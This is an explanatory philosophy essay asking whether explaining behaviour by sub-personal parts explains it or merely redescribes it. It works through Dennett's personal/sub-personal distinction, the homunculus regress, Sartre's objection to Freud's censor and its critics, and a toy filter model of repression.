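# Explaining behaviour by sub-personal parts: explanation or redescription?

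## What is it to explain behaviour by parts, and what would make that a redescription?

Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks often explain what a whole does by what happens in its parts. A psychoanalyst may attribute a patient's silence to a censor that keeps a wish out of consciousness. An engineer may attribute a chatbot's false answer to one component of the network. Some of these explanations are plainly good, but critics suspect that others only redescribe the behaviour, attributing it to a part instead of the whole. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell the two apart.

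A man goes to a doctor because he cannot work and wants to know why. He comes on time, pays his bills, answers questions at length and insists, apparently sincerely, that he wants to find the cause. But whenever the doctor nears the truth, the man changes the subject. He remembers an errand, finds the question silly, or asks how long treatment usually takes. Once the doctor moves on, he is helpful again. If the doctor asks what just happened, he says that nothing did.

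The man loses his train of thought only when it matters, which is odd because a wandering mind would do so at any point. So it looks as if somebody or something is keeping track of what the truth is, though the man sincerely denies that he is doing so.

A friend of the man would probably say "he is avoiding it". On the friend's view, the man has some idea of what the doctor will say and steers away from it because he does not want to hear it. The difficulty is that he also came to the doctor and asked to hear it. Someone who says "something in him blocks it" attributes the blocking to a part of the man rather than to the man himself. On this account, he wants the truth, and a part of him that he knows nothing about keeps it from him.

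The second account may add a lot to the first if a process in the man does the blocking and the doctor can describe it. She has then learned how he works, which the friend never claimed to know. But if all anyone can tell her about the "something" is that it makes him change the subject near the truth, the second account only renames the fact she started with.

### The personal and the sub-personal level

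The usual vocabulary for the two accounts comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969) he distinguished explaining things in terms of people, and what they feel and do, from explaining them at a "sub-personal level", in terms of brains and what happens in nerves. At the personal level, one describes a whole person by what she believes, wants, intends and does. At the sub-personal level, one describes her parts and what they do, where a part is any subdivision of the mind or brain that does something, or that a theorist supposes to do something. (For neural networks the usual word is "component".)

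Dennett's example was pain. Once someone has explained that a woman is in pain, that she knows which part of her hurts, and that this made her react as she did, there is nothing more to add in those terms. Explaining further means talking about her nerves instead of about the woman and her sensations. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, quotes and defends Dennett's passage, and adds that the personal level covers reasons as well as sensations. A person may move her hand because it hurts, or because she has a reason to move it.

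Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that the distinction is between two kinds of explanation, and that it is an instance of a wider contrast not specific to minds. A horizontal explanation accounts for an event by earlier events, as when we say that a window broke because someone threw a stone. A vertical explanation accounts for a feature of a thing by features of its parts, as when we say that glass shatters the way it does because of its molecular structure. (The names come from drawing time from left to right and small things underneath large ones.) Everyday explanations of what people do are horizontal, such as "She took an umbrella because she had heard the forecast and wanted to stay dry." Sub-personal explanations are vertical, and they typically account for an ability, such as seeing depth or learning a language.

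We can ask two questions about the patient. The first is why he changed the subject at that moment, and the horizontal answer is that the doctor had just come close to something he did not want to discuss. The second is how he manages to do this week after week, so precisely and without noticing. This question is about an ability, and a vertical answer to it has to mention what he is made of. "Something in him blocks it" could answer either question, and people who offer it seldom specify which. It competes with "he is avoiding it" if it answers the first question, but it need not if it answers the second, because it can then explain how he avoids it.

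Drayson warns against equating "sub-personal" with "unconscious". A psychoanalyst who explains the swerve by a wish that the patient cannot report is still explaining it by an earlier mental state of the patient. Arguably, that is a personal, horizontal explanation like any other. A Freudian account of the man might therefore contain no parts in the relevant sense until the analyst adds an agency, such as the censor, whose function is to keep the wish out of consciousness.

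Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* examines a related mistake, which is to treat a distinction between kinds of explanation as one between kinds of state. Many writers call a state "sub-personal" when the person has no conscious access to it and cannot reason from it. The standard example is early vision, where the visual system converts light intensities into information about edges, and nobody has beliefs about the equations involved. The philosopher Stephen Stich had already named such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, in 1978. But on some theories an ordinary belief is also a state of some subsystem, so the same state can appear in both a personal and a sub-personal explanation. The patient's inability to report the block therefore doesn't show that a part of him, rather than he himself, does the blocking.

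### Redescription

The stock example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, which stages a mock examination for a medical degree. A doctor asks the candidate why opium induces sleep. He replies that it contains a sleep-inducing power (*virtus dormitiva* in the play's mock Latin, hence the English "dormitive virtue"), which by its nature relaxes the senses. The chorus praises this answer, and it helps him pass. When another doctor asks why rhubarb and senna purge the bile, the candidate replies that they contain a purgative power. Philosophers often retell the scene with a doctor, rather than the candidate, giving the answer about opium.

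A redescription restates the fact to be explained in other words and implies nothing further about the case. "Opium makes people sleep" and "opium has a power to make people sleep" state very nearly the same fact, though the second does rule out a few things, for instance that people sleep after taking opium merely because they take it at bedtime. Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, points out that "dormitive virtue" has become a standard example of failed explanation, although current work in metaphysics appears to permit explanations with a strikingly similar structure. Part of that work concerns dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility. "The vase broke because it was fragile" explains little, but it is not obviously empty, since a sturdy vase might have survived the fall.

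So emptiness is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much a speaker commits herself to beyond the fact she set out to explain. A chemist who says that opium makes people sleepy because it contains morphine is also committed to saying that morphine on its own should make people drowsy, and that opium should work much less well without it. She could be wrong about either, whereas the candidate in the play runs hardly any risk of that kind.

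Suppose the doctor writes "blocking mechanism" in her notes on the patient. When a colleague asks what the mechanism does, she says it steers the patient away from the truth. When he asks how she knows it is there, she says the patient keeps steering away from the truth. Her "blocking mechanism" is a dormitive virtue, which is easy to miss because the phrase sounds like the name of a thing found inside the patient, the way chemists found morphine in opium.

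### The homunculus and the regress

Some accounts of parts imply something beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain, but still fail to explain it. Suppose someone wonders how people see. He learns that the eye forms an image and that nerves run from the eye to the brain, and he concludes that the images arrive on a kind of screen in the brain, where an inner viewer watches them. His account isn't strictly a redescription, because it implies a screen and a viewer that an anatomist could look for.

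If we explain how a person sees by putting a viewer inside her who watches a screen, we must also explain how that viewer sees the screen. If seeing always takes an inner image and someone to watch it, the viewer needs another image and a second viewer inside him, and so on without end. If he can see without a viewer of his own, then perhaps the person could too, and there was no need to put anyone inside her.

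Philosophers call a part a homunculus, Latin for "little man", when a theorist ascribes to it the same abilities as the whole it is supposed to explain. The endless series of such parts is the regress. Drayson connects the worry with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and states it for thinking as well as seeing: explaining a person's ability to learn, think or decide by an inner learner, thinker or decider only postpones the problem. Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner distrusted all mental vocabulary for inner parts for similar reasons. Dennett answered that the series ends if the parts at each step have less ability than the whole they make up.

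The "something" in the patient looks like a homunculus once we list what it must do. It has to follow the conversation, recognise which questions lead towards the truth (which seems to require knowing the truth), and change the subject naturally enough that the man notices nothing. That list is close to a full description of a person who is avoiding something. Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar objection to Freud's censor.

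Redescription and regress are different faults, though one explanation can have both. The doctor who writes "blocking mechanism" in her notes implies nothing new. If she adds that the mechanism understands the questions and wants to spare the patient, she implies quite a lot, and must then explain how the mechanism understands and wants.

### Do parts relocate the facts about the whole, or explain them?

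On one view, explaining behaviour by parts either just moves the facts about the whole to the parts or changes the subject. Hornsby gives a careful version of this view. She thinks the study of the brain has plenty to do, but that it answers "how" questions, such as how people's brains and nervous systems enable them to move an arm at will, recognise a face or do a sum, and cannot answer the "why" questions that people ask about one another. If a woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, it is clear what difference her thought made, since she would have taken another bus had she thought otherwise. Hornsby holds that nobody can restate this explanation in terms of what happens inside the woman. She contrasts this with a gas, whose pressure and volume physicists explain by the gas laws and then again by the motion of its molecules.

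She supports this with an argument about moving a hand. Descartes thought that the soul moves the body by way of a gland in the middle of the brain. The soul wills the hand to move, but it can directly move only the gland. A rational being who moves one thing by means of another has to know how the second affects the first, as someone who raises a blind knows what pulling the cord will do. But rational beings generally know nothing about glands. Hornsby argues that the same difficulty arises if a piece of brain takes the soul's place, because it is too far from the hand to move it directly and does not know how to move it indirectly. The person can simply move her hand, but the account no longer includes her. Hornsby expects physicalists to reply that they never credited any piece of brain with a person's powers. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but they still have to explain which powers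 they do credit it with.

On the other view, a person's sub-personal parts can explain the person's behaviour. This view is modelled on a method that psychologists began to use around 1960. They split an ability of the whole person, such as seeing depth, into smaller ones, such as telling inputs apart or evaluating information, and assign each to a subsystem. In 1978 Dennett described the aim as explaining the whole person's behaviour as the outcome of interactions between these subsystems. Hornsby reads this as a retreat from Dennett's 1969 position. Drayson instead reads Dennett as having drawn the distinction between personal and sub-personal explanation to defend this sort of psychology, and holds that the distinction itself leaves open how the two kinds of explanation are related.

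Those who think that parts explain behaviour can point to cases where a theorist knows something about a part that no one could have learned from the person as a whole. In Dennett's example, some levels of the visual system must have access to information about changes in the inner ear and about the eyes' quick jumps, but the person has no such access. Asking her what she believes or wants while she looks round a room would never have revealed this. The claim may have other faults, but it does not restate the fact that she can see the room.

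Whether citing parts explains behaviour or only redescribes it may well differ from case to case. For seeing depth, there is hardly any personal-level explanation for the parts to compete with, since at that level a person can simply see how far away the door is. But "He is avoiding it" already explains the patient's swerves to some extent, so someone who brings in a part has to add something that did not follow from that.

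Much also depends on how the theorist specifies the part. One doctor might tell a colleague that a part of the patient does not want him to know. Another might propose that certain topics have come to make the patient anxious, and that he has acquired the habit of changing the subject because it relieves the anxiety. On her account, nothing in him needs to understand what he is hiding. Her proposal implies that he should also avoid harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, and that he should do so less when something else has calmed him. She may be wrong about both, whereas "he is avoiding it" leaves both open. The first doctor's proposal has no such implications as it stands, though he could add some, for instance by specifying what the part can recognise and what it would miss.

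## What was Sartre's objection to Freud's censor?

Sigmund Freud, the Viennese doctor who founded psychoanalysis, met many patients like the man who changes the subject. When he asked them to say whatever came to mind, they fell silent or digressed as they neared certain topics. He called this resistance, and took it as a sign that some force in the patient was keeping a wish out of consciousness, a process he called repression.

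Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), agreed that patients resist but thought Freud's explanation of this failed. As Sartre presents the theory, Freud splits the mind into an id, which contains the drives, and an ego, which contains what the person is conscious of. A censor between them decides which wishes may become conscious. Sartre objected, roughly, that the censor would have to hide something from itself, and the theory was supposed to explain how anyone can do that.

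Sartre calls hiding something from oneself bad faith (*mauvaise foi*). He describes it as a lie to oneself within a single consciousness, so his argument starts from what an ordinary lie involves.

### The argument

1. A liar knows the truth. A man who passes on a falsehood that he believes is mistaken, and he isn't lying. The liar also knows that he means to deceive, and makes no attempt to hide this from himself. (Sartre admits that real liars often half believe their own story, and places them somewhere between lying and bad faith.)

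2. A lie needs a victim who does not know the truth. Two people can easily play these roles, because neither can see the other's thoughts.

3. Someone who lies to himself has to play both. As deceiver he must know the truth, and know it very exactly if he is to conceal it well. As victim he must not know it. He also has to do both at once. If he had known the truth last year and forgotten it since, there would be something like two people again, an earlier one and a later one. Sartre sees a further difficulty, because he thinks that we are always to some extent aware of what we are doing. A man who deliberately sets about lying to himself will notice, and then the lie fails.

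4. Psychoanalysis gets round this by dividing the man. Suppose he feels an urge to steal a book from a stall, and puts it down to the book's rarity or price. The analyst traces the urge to a need to punish himself, which goes back to his childhood feelings about his parents. The man can find this out only as he would find it out about somebody else, by weighing a hypothesis. He was wrong about his own motive without having lied about it. Sartre calls this "a lie without a liar".

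5. But the patient resists. He refuses to speak, gives fantastic accounts of his dreams, or breaks off the treatment, and he does so when the analyst is getting close. A table doesn't care what anyone conjectures about it, so whatever resists cannot be a mere thing. Which part of the patient is it?

6. It cannot be the ego. The ego knows no more about the hidden wish than the analyst does, so it cannot tell that he is getting close. Besides, it was the ego that decided to seek treatment. Somebody might say that the analyst's findings alarm the patient, and that he wants to get away while pretending to himself that he wants to go on. Sartre replies that this is just bad faith, in full consciousness, and that the unconscious no longer explains anything.

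7. It cannot be the hidden wish either. The wish is trying to get out, which puts it on the analyst's side.

8. That leaves the censor. It lets through hunger, thirst and acceptable sexual wishes and stops others, so it has to choose. It must recognise the forbidden wish, recognise it as one to stop, and see where the analyst's questions are leading. Sartre holds that all knowing includes an awareness of knowing, so the censor must be aware of all this.

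9. The censor is therefore aware of the wish, and aware of it precisely in order not to be conscious of it. That is bad faith. Freud has moved the lie to oneself from the patient to the censor, and his division of the mind comes down to a choice of words.

Sartre moves rather quickly at the end of his argument and doesn't discuss whether the censor, which knows about the wish, could lie to the ego, which doesn't, as one person lies to another. Such a censor would have nothing to hide from itself, so it would not be in bad faith. It is fairly clear how Sartre could reply: this censor knows the truth and means to deceive, so the lie again has a liar, who is a second mind inside the patient. Morag (2023), in *Sartre's bad faith, the Freudian unconscious, and a case of #METOO*, places this at the heart of Sartre's criticism and describes the censor as "a little person within us, a homunculus".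 A theorist who accepts the little person escapes the paradox, but has to explain how one part of a person can deceive another, and may no longer be talking about *self*-deception.

The other weak point is the claim that nothing can know without being aware of knowing. Sartre hardly argues for it. He cites the philosopher Alain's saying that to know is to know that one knows, and adapts it. Whether selecting something requires awareness of selecting it is a separate dispute. If it doesn't, Sartre can't conclude that the censor is in bad faith. He can still point out that the censor has to recognise wishes, follow a conversation and choose, which is a lot for a part of a person to do.

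The critic Eugene Goodheart mentions two other reasons Sartre has for disliking the unconscious. One is ontological, that we know the id only by hypothesis and never observe it, and the other is moral, that dividing a person in two contributes to bad faith. The argument about the censor depends on neither. Someone who accepts things she can't observe, such as atoms, still has to explain how the censor works.

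### The disguised wish and Stekel's patients

In the course notes *Jean-Paul Sartre's Being and Nothingness*, Spade (1996) counts three lines of attack on Freud. One is the argument from resistance, and another concerns the unity of the mind. Freud thought that a repressed wish often reaches consciousness in disguise, as a dream, a symptom or the urge to steal a book. Sartre asks how a wish could disguise itself. It would have to be aware that it had been repressed because of what it is, and it would need a plan for looking like something else. Yet Freud's theory describes a drive as a blind push towards expression.

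Sartre then asks why satisfying a forbidden wish in symbolic form can bring pleasure or anguish. He thinks neither feeling would make sense if the patient had no idea what the symbol stood for, so the patient must dimly grasp the goal as something he both wants and forbids himself. Because Freud has divided the mind, Sartre argues, Freud can connect the wish with the symptom only by a kind of magic, like the bond that supposedly joins a person under a spell to a wax doll made in his likeness.

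Freud's own account of disguise differs a little from the one Sartre attacks. In a passage of the *New Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis* (1933) that Spade translates, Freud describes a dream as the outcome of a struggle between a power that wants to express something and another that opposes it. They usually reach a compromise in which the wish is expressed, but only in a toned-down and deformed version, and Freud attributes the deforming to the opposing side. So the wish needs no plan. The two opposing forces produce a result that looks like neither, much as a swimmer crossing a strong current lands at a spot nobody chose.

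This explanation works for dreams that are merely garbled. But Freud also says that the opposing side sometimes replaces the forbidden message with another that shows no trace of it. A collision between two forces explains this less easily, because making such a replacement seems to require knowing what the original message was. Sartre was probably wrong to look for the necessary skill in the wish, but that skill still needs to be explained.

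His point about pleasure and anguish seems weaker. People often feel better or worse without knowing why. A man may be cheerful all morning because the sun is out and never realise that this is the reason. Similarly, a disguised satisfaction could presumably please someone who doesn't know what it satisfies.

Sartre's third argument draws on cases from Wilhelm Stekel, a Viennese psychiatrist who had moved away from orthodox psychoanalysis. Stekel wrote that whenever he could pursue an investigation far enough, he found the crux of the psychosis was conscious. Some of his patients were women who had become frigid after infidelity in their marriages. Their husbands told Stekel that the women had shown signs of pleasure, which the women fiercely denied. But several admitted that they prepared for sex by turning their thoughts to other things, such as the household accounts.

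On Sartre's reading, these women hide from themselves a pleasure they can hardly fail to notice, since they are the ones distracting themselves from it. Each wants to prove to herself that she is frigid, so she is not being cynical, but she has to recognise the pleasure in order to turn away from it. Sartre sees no need for an unconscious complex or a censor to explain this.

The evidence for this reading is poor. It is a husband's word against his wife's about what she felt, and bodily signs of arousal do not establish that she enjoyed anything. A woman who thinks about the accounts because she can't bear to sleep with an unfaithful husband may be deceiving nobody. The admissions about distraction are more useful to Sartre, because they suggest that a person can steer her attention away from something by ordinary means, without a hidden agency doing it for her. That is an alternative to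 the censor for some cases, though Stekel's patients can't show that it covers all the cases Freud had in mind.

### Bad faith in an undivided mind

Sartre's alternative to the censor is clearest in his example of a woman who goes out with a man for the first time. She knows his intentions and knows she will have to decide about them sooner or later, but she wants to put that off, so she takes everything he says at face value. When he tells her that he finds her attractive, she hears a respectful compliment and ignores the desire. Then he takes her hand. Leaving it there would encourage him, and withdrawing it would spoil the evening. She leaves it in his like a thing, without noticing that she is doing so, because at that moment she is talking about life in lofty terms.

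Sartre explains how she manages this by distinguishing two sides of a human being. Facticity is the facts about a person, such as her body, past and position. Transcendence is her ability to go beyond those facts towards what she might do or become. The two belong together, and bad faith means sliding from one to the other whenever it helps. The woman enjoys the man's desire by treating it as something that has already risen above the physical, while she treats her own body as an object to which things merely happen.

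This is also the background to Sartre's formula that human reality "is what it is not" and "is not what it is". Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026), in *'A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis'*, argue that the formula only appears contradictory, because it uses "is" in two senses. Something can define a person without yet being true of her, as the degree a student still lacks helps to define what she is, and something can also be true of her without defining her. A person therefore always has some room to say "that isn't really me", and the woman with her hand in the man's takes advantage of this.

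To explain how she can be aware of what she is doing and still miss it, Sartre relies on a kind of awareness that falls short of knowledge. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff give his example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man is thinking about the cigarettes, not about himself, yet if someone asks what he is doing, he can immediately say that he is counting. He was aware of counting all along without making it an object of thought. Aucouturier, in *Sartre critique de l'inconscient freudien*, points out that Sartre puts a good deal of what Freud calls unconscious into this category. For Sartre, a person can live out a basic choice in full consciousness and still not *know* what it is.

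Aucouturier also quotes Sartre's remark that one puts oneself in bad faith as one goes to sleep, and is in bad faith as one dreams. Going to sleep is in a sense something we do, and we often arrange for it, but nobody falls asleep by watching himself closely. If bad faith is like that, the cynical self-liar who catches himself in the act is a poor model for it.

The paradox goes away to a fair extent, because Sartre no longer treats bad faith as a lie in the strict sense, though he doesn't say so. The woman just doesn't raise the question of whether the man has designs on her, and she keeps her mind on things that make it easy not to. She isn't contradicting herself, because she never tells herself that he has no designs on her while knowing that he does.

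But the cigarette example does not fit the woman or the patient very well. The man counting his cigarettes answers at once when asked what he is doing. The woman probably would not answer "I'm putting off a decision", and the patient who changes the subject says that nothing happened. Something prevents them from reporting what they are aware of, and Freud introduced repression to explain exactly this. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff write that people in bad faith conceal the truth from themselves without knowing that they are concealing anything. This may be right, but a Freudian could reasonably ask why Sartre thinks a whole person can do this but a censor can't. Sartre's best answer is probably that if a whole person can do it, we don't need a censor to explain it.

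Eshleman (2010), in *The Misplaced Chapter on Bad Faith*, argues that readers cannot properly understand bad faith from this chapter, because Sartre starts from simplified claims about consciousness and freedom that he gives up later in the book. That may rescue Sartre's positive account from some of these difficulties, but it doesn't much affect his argument against the censor, which he presents as complete in this chapter.

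### Did Sartre read Freud correctly?

Several scholars think Sartre attacked a theory Freud did not hold. Spade notes that Freud speaks of censorship mainly when discussing dreams, to explain their distortion. Freud's general terms are repression and resistance. He says in the *New Introductory Lectures* that "dream-censor" was his name for the restraining force while he was studying dreams in isolation. This difference in terms doesn't weaken Sartre's objection much, since he could make the same argument about whatever does the repressing.

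A more important question is what Freud thought does the repressing. In *Inhibitions, Symptoms and Anxiety* (1926) he writes that repression comes from the ego. In the *New Introductory Lectures* he says that the superego, the side of the ego that makes demands and forbids things, either carries out the repression itself or has the obedient ego do it. He also describes the ego as the organised part of the id, and says that it would be "completely unjustified" to picture the two as opposing camps. Sartre's picture of an id and an ego with a guarded frontier between them looks a lot like the one Freud rejects.

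Aucouturier concludes that Sartre's criticism partly misses its target. Freud's ego represses wishes and resists the analyst, and it can itself be unconscious, so Sartre is wrong to equate it with consciousness. She quotes the philosopher David Archard, who thinks Sartre read Freud as if Freud were describing multiple personalities. According to Archard, Freud's conscious and unconscious are two conflicting systems of forces that obey different principles, and the unconscious is not a duplicate of the conscious mind. Aucouturier herself treats Freud's divisions as a way of describing mental life that helps to explain it, not as a claim that the mind contains separate entities. But she concedes to Sartre that Freud never makes clear what kind of existence he thinks the unconscious has, and that he sometimes writes as though he had discovered a thing.

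Silveira (2016), in *Má-fé e inconsciente*, goes further and disputes nearly every step of the argument from resistance. Sartre asks which part of the patient resists and expects a single answer. By 1926 Freud distinguished five kinds of resistance:

- Three of them come from the ego: repression itself, resistance that arises from the patient's feelings towards the analyst, and reluctance to lose the advantages of being ill.
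- One comes from the id, which tends to repeat old patterns.
- One comes from the superego, and shows itself as guilt and a need for punishment.

Freud based the last kind on patients who got worse as the treatment went on. He thought they held on to their suffering as a punishment, though they felt ill rather than guilty. Silveira uses this to answer Sartre's suggestion that a patient who wants treatment and also wants to escape it must be in bad faith with full awareness. Freud would agree that the patient wants both but deny that he is aware of it.

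She also thinks Sartre misunderstands what patients resist. In Freud's view, a patient can listen to an interpretation, and even remember it, without the repression lifting. He then has the idea both as something the analyst told him and as an unconscious trace of something he lived through. He resists working through the material himself. If so, no part of him has to compare the analyst's theory with the hidden truth.

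This is a good reply to Sartre's claim about comparison, and the list of five undermines his argument by elimination. A tendency to repeat old patterns can operate without any information about the analyst's progress. But Sartre needs only one kind of resistance that depends on what is being hidden, and repression seems to be one. Freud reports that patients' associations break down or stray as they approach the repressed material, and this timing still needs an explanation.

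Freud also considered whether unconscious mental life might belong to a second consciousness. Silveira sets out three objections that Freud raised to this idea in 1915, long before Sartre wrote. First, a consciousness unknown to its owner lacks the most important feature of consciousness. Second, analysis turns up many independent unconscious processes, so we might need an unlimited number of extra consciousnesses. Third, these processes work so differently from conscious ones that a second conscious mind would be a misleading model for them. Sartre and Freud therefore agree that an unconscious consciousness is absurd, but Freud infers that censoring must happen without consciousness, while Sartre infers that it can't happen at all.

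### Does an unconscious ego answer the objection?

Sartre argued that the ego cannot be the source of the patient's resistance because it knows only what is conscious, so it cannot tell when the analyst is getting close. This argument no longer works once part of the ego is unconscious, because that ego might well be able to tell. It could also both seek treatment and obstruct it, since different parts of it can work toward different ends.

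Sartre could ask his question again, though. If a Freudian says that the unconscious part of the ego steers the patient away from the dangerous topic, she has told us where this happens, but that part must still be able to do everything the censor had to do.

Freud's refusal to see the ego and the id as two camps may even make things harder for him. Dividing the mind supplied a deceiver and a victim. If the ego and the id are far apart, with an intelligent censor between them, we can easily see how one could be ignorant of what the other knows, but the censor looks like a second person. Treating the ego as only the organised part of the id, which does its own repressing, removes the second person but leaves Freud without an explanation of how the patient stays ignorant.

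Freud's defenders reply that the repressing part can know things without being aware of them. Silveira says that the censor knows, and that its knowledge is separate from consciousness. On her account, unconscious ideas carry meaning without being in words, and a tendency to avoid displeasure regulates them automatically. They are neither blind forces nor small acts of thought. Webber (2019), in *Bad faith and the unconscious*, describes Freud as distinguishing rationally structured aspects of the mind from purely mechanistic ones. If repression is rational, Sartre will ask who does the reasoning, and if it is mechanical, he will ask how a mechanism picks out the right topics. Silveira's description falls somewhere in between and may be correct, but a defender of Freud still has to explain how something automatic can respond to what an idea means.

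Freud comes closest to doing this in *The Question of Lay Analysis* (1926), where he describes a weak ego that senses danger in a demand from the id and cannot master it. The ego treats the danger as if it came from outside and runs away, withdrawing from that part of the id and leaving it to its fate. Running away requires much less than deceiving does. A man who is afraid of dogs can cross the street when he hears barking without knowing whose dog it is or whether it bites. Freud's account is also close to the second doctor's idea that the patient changes the subject out of anxious habit. Freud says that patients sometimes feel uneasy as they get near the repressed topic, as one would expect if they were fleeing it.

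But Freud doesn't keep to this modest account. In the same passage the ego surmises that satisfying the wish would lead to a collision with the outside world, and to surmise this it must understand quite a lot about the wish and the world. In the *New Introductory Lectures* the superego gives orders and the ego obeys. Sartre's objection is strong against parts like these. It is much weaker against a part that only detects a danger and turns away, unless he can show that even this requires the part to be aware of what it has detected.

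## Can a part select what to hide without knowing that it does so?

Sartre's argument that the censor is in bad faith assumes that all knowing includes an awareness of knowing. If he is wrong about that, something in the patient could pick out a forbidden wish without the patient or the censor being aware of it.

Sartre gives a thin argument for the premise in the introduction to *Being and Nothingness*. If a man were conscious of a table without being aware that he was, his consciousness would be ignorant of itself. It would then be an unconscious consciousness, which Sartre calls absurd. He also argues that if knowing the table required a second act of knowing, directed at the first, the second would require a third, and so on without end. He therefore treats the awareness as an aspect of the first act rather than a separate one.

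Freud agreed that an unconscious consciousness is absurd, but Sartre's argument shows at most that *conscious* knowing includes awareness of itself. To apply the argument to the censor, Sartre has to assume that the censor's knowing is conscious, which Freud denies.

Freud replied with a case, and Wakefield (2018) quotes his account of it in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*. A doctor orders a hypnotised man to do something at a set moment after he wakes. The man wakes with no memory of the order, but when the moment comes, the idea of doing it occurs to him and he does it. Freud concluded that the order had been "active and unconscious at the same time". A sceptic can reply that the order left only a physical disposition in the brain, and that nothing mental happened until the idea occurred to him. But even the sceptic has to grant that something in the man responded when the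 moment came, though he wasn't aware of waiting for it.

### Discriminating, representing and being aware

Sartre conflates three claims about the censor. One is that it *discriminates*, meaning only that it treats some wishes differently from others. A coin-operated washing machine discriminates in this sense when it rejects a foreign coin for being too light, although nothing inside it represents foreign coins.

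Another possibility is that the censor *represents* what it discriminates. Something in it would then have to stand for the forbidden wish, and could misrepresent it. A ticket gate that stores a list of stolen cards is a simple example. If a man reports his card stolen and then finds it, the gate will still stop him because its list wrongly marks the card as stolen.

The last is that the censor is *aware* of discriminating, as a ticket inspector is aware of turning a passenger back.

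The patient loses his thread only when the conversation nears the truth, which is good evidence that something in him discriminates between topics. It is also some evidence that this something represents the topic, because the doctor can raise it in many wordings that share little except their subject. But the behaviour is not evidence that it is aware of what it hides. Sartre infers awareness from his premise alone, and he needs it because a thing that hides a wish without being aware of the wish is not lying to itself.

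Wakefield points to a finding in cognitive science that is a fairly strong counterexample to the premise. When one meaning of a word becomes active, an unconscious process inhibits the alternatives. Someone who reads "bank" in a sentence about mortgages doesn't notice that something in her has selected the financial meaning over the river one. Sartre could insist that she was dimly aware of rejecting the other meaning, but she can't report it even when asked, so it is hard to see what would support him.

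### A filter with an anxiety score

Suppose a filter controls which of a man's memories reach his consciousness. Every memory, including the memory of a wish, has a score that starts at 0. Whenever the memory comes to mind, its score moves halfway towards the distress that follows, rated from 0 to 10. The filter blocks any memory with a score above 6.

As a boy, the man wishes his baby brother dead. He says so at dinner and his father hits him. His distress is a 10, so the wish's score goes from 0 to 5. A week later the wish comes back and terrifies him just as much, so its score rises to 7.5, and from then on the filter blocks it. Hunger never causes him more than a 2 for distress, because somebody feeds him, so its score stays below 2 however often he is hungry.

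The filter has let hunger through and stopped the forbidden wish, as Sartre says a censor must. But it is not aware of either wish. It contains only a list of numbers and a rule. The 7.5 stands for past distress, if it stands for anything, and nothing in the filter stands for the brother or for the fact that the wish is forbidden.

This account does more than redescribe the man's silence. A blocked memory never comes to mind, so its score never changes, which would explain why he still avoids the subject at forty, long after his father's death. If someone could get him to recall the wish calmly, the score would drop to 3.75 and the block should lift. If scores moved more slowly, lifting the block would take several sessions. A wish that never caused him any distress should reach consciousness at least once, however shameful it is.

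One problem with the filter is that it would block too much. Krickel (2024), in *A psychological “how-possibly” model of repression*, points out that people do not repress everything unpleasant. Someone with a stomach ache pays full attention to it, looks up the symptoms and plans to see a doctor. She proposes that people repress only feelings that conflict with their self-image or with norms they have made their own.

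Her example is a woman who falls in love with her best friend's partner. At first the woman recognises the desire for what it is. It clashes with her wish to be a good friend, and she feels something like shame, which makes her turn on impulse to something else, such as her work, much as people look away from something disgusting. This happens every time she sees him. Eventually the turning away becomes a habit, and the desire triggers it before she has thought about the desire at all. If somebody then asks why she always changes the subject when her friend mentions the relationship, she is likely to give a wrong explanation and believe it.

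In this model, the woman recognised her desire earlier, and a habit now keeps it hidden without anyone having to recognise it again. Sartre would say that she is then no longer deceiving herself, because she knew about the desire earlier but doesn't know about it now. Krickel can accept that, because she set out to explain repression rather than lying to oneself. However, her model covers only feelings that the person once identified correctly. She says that, as far as she knows, nobody has tested whether this sort of shift of attention can become automatic.

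### Too simple or too clever

Freud and Sartre both describe patients who do things that the filter could not do, such as inventing a false dream. The filter can only block a memory or let it through. Suppose the man dreams that he has lost an umbrella, and the umbrella is a disguise for his brother. Whatever chose the umbrella had to find something related to the wish but remote enough that he wouldn't see the connection, so it had to know what would give the wish away. The filter could produce something a little like this by accident if it blocked the brother and the nearest memory with a low score came up instead, such as a puppy the family had that year. But then the substitute would be whatever lies closest, so many of the disguises should be easy to see through.

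The filter also can't detect that a question is leading towards the brother. The doctor asks, "How many of you were there at home?" This question scores low, though it leads to the brother in two more steps. The filter responds to what is in the man's mind now, so it should let him answer and stop him only when he gets to the brother. If he suddenly remembers an errand at the first question, something in him has seen where it leads.

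The filter account can be partly repaired here too. Scores might spread backwards from a frightening memory to whatever usually comes just before it, as a dog that hates the vet comes to hate the car park. After a few sessions, the question about the household would itself be frightening. But this works only for lines of questioning the man has been through before. A doctor could check by approaching the memory through a new line of questioning. If only a filter is at work, the man should keep answering until the questions have almost reached the memory.

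A censor simple enough to work without understanding anything explains the blanks in the patient's memory, but not the invented dreams or the foresight. A censor that explained those too would have to understand the wish, the conversation and the doctor, so it would be the person again rather than a part of the person.

How serious this problem is depends on what patients do. Perhaps they mostly go blank when they are already close to the topic, and their analysts have read the clever diversions into what they say. If so, the simple censor may be enough to explain their behaviour. If the diversions are real, the defender's best hope is probably to explain the clever censor as a combination of several simpler parts.

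### Repression without a censor

Freud met a related problem in his own theory. According to Wakefield, he assumed for years that any mental state a person can't bring to consciousness must be repressed. But patients are usually unaware of their own repressing, so they would have to repress that act too, then repress the second act, and so on without end. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Freud dropped this assumption and accepted that defences can be unconscious without being repressed. Wakefield thinks this brought him close to the idea of automatic inhibition that cognitive scientists now study. It stops the regress but doesn't explain how a defence selects what to hide.

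The psychologist Simon Boag has tried to explain repression without a censoring agent. Like Sartre, he thinks it is contradictory that a person must know a wish in order to hide it from herself. He objects that a censor removes the contradiction only by adding a second knower. Besides, the only evidence for a censor is the censoring it is supposed to explain.

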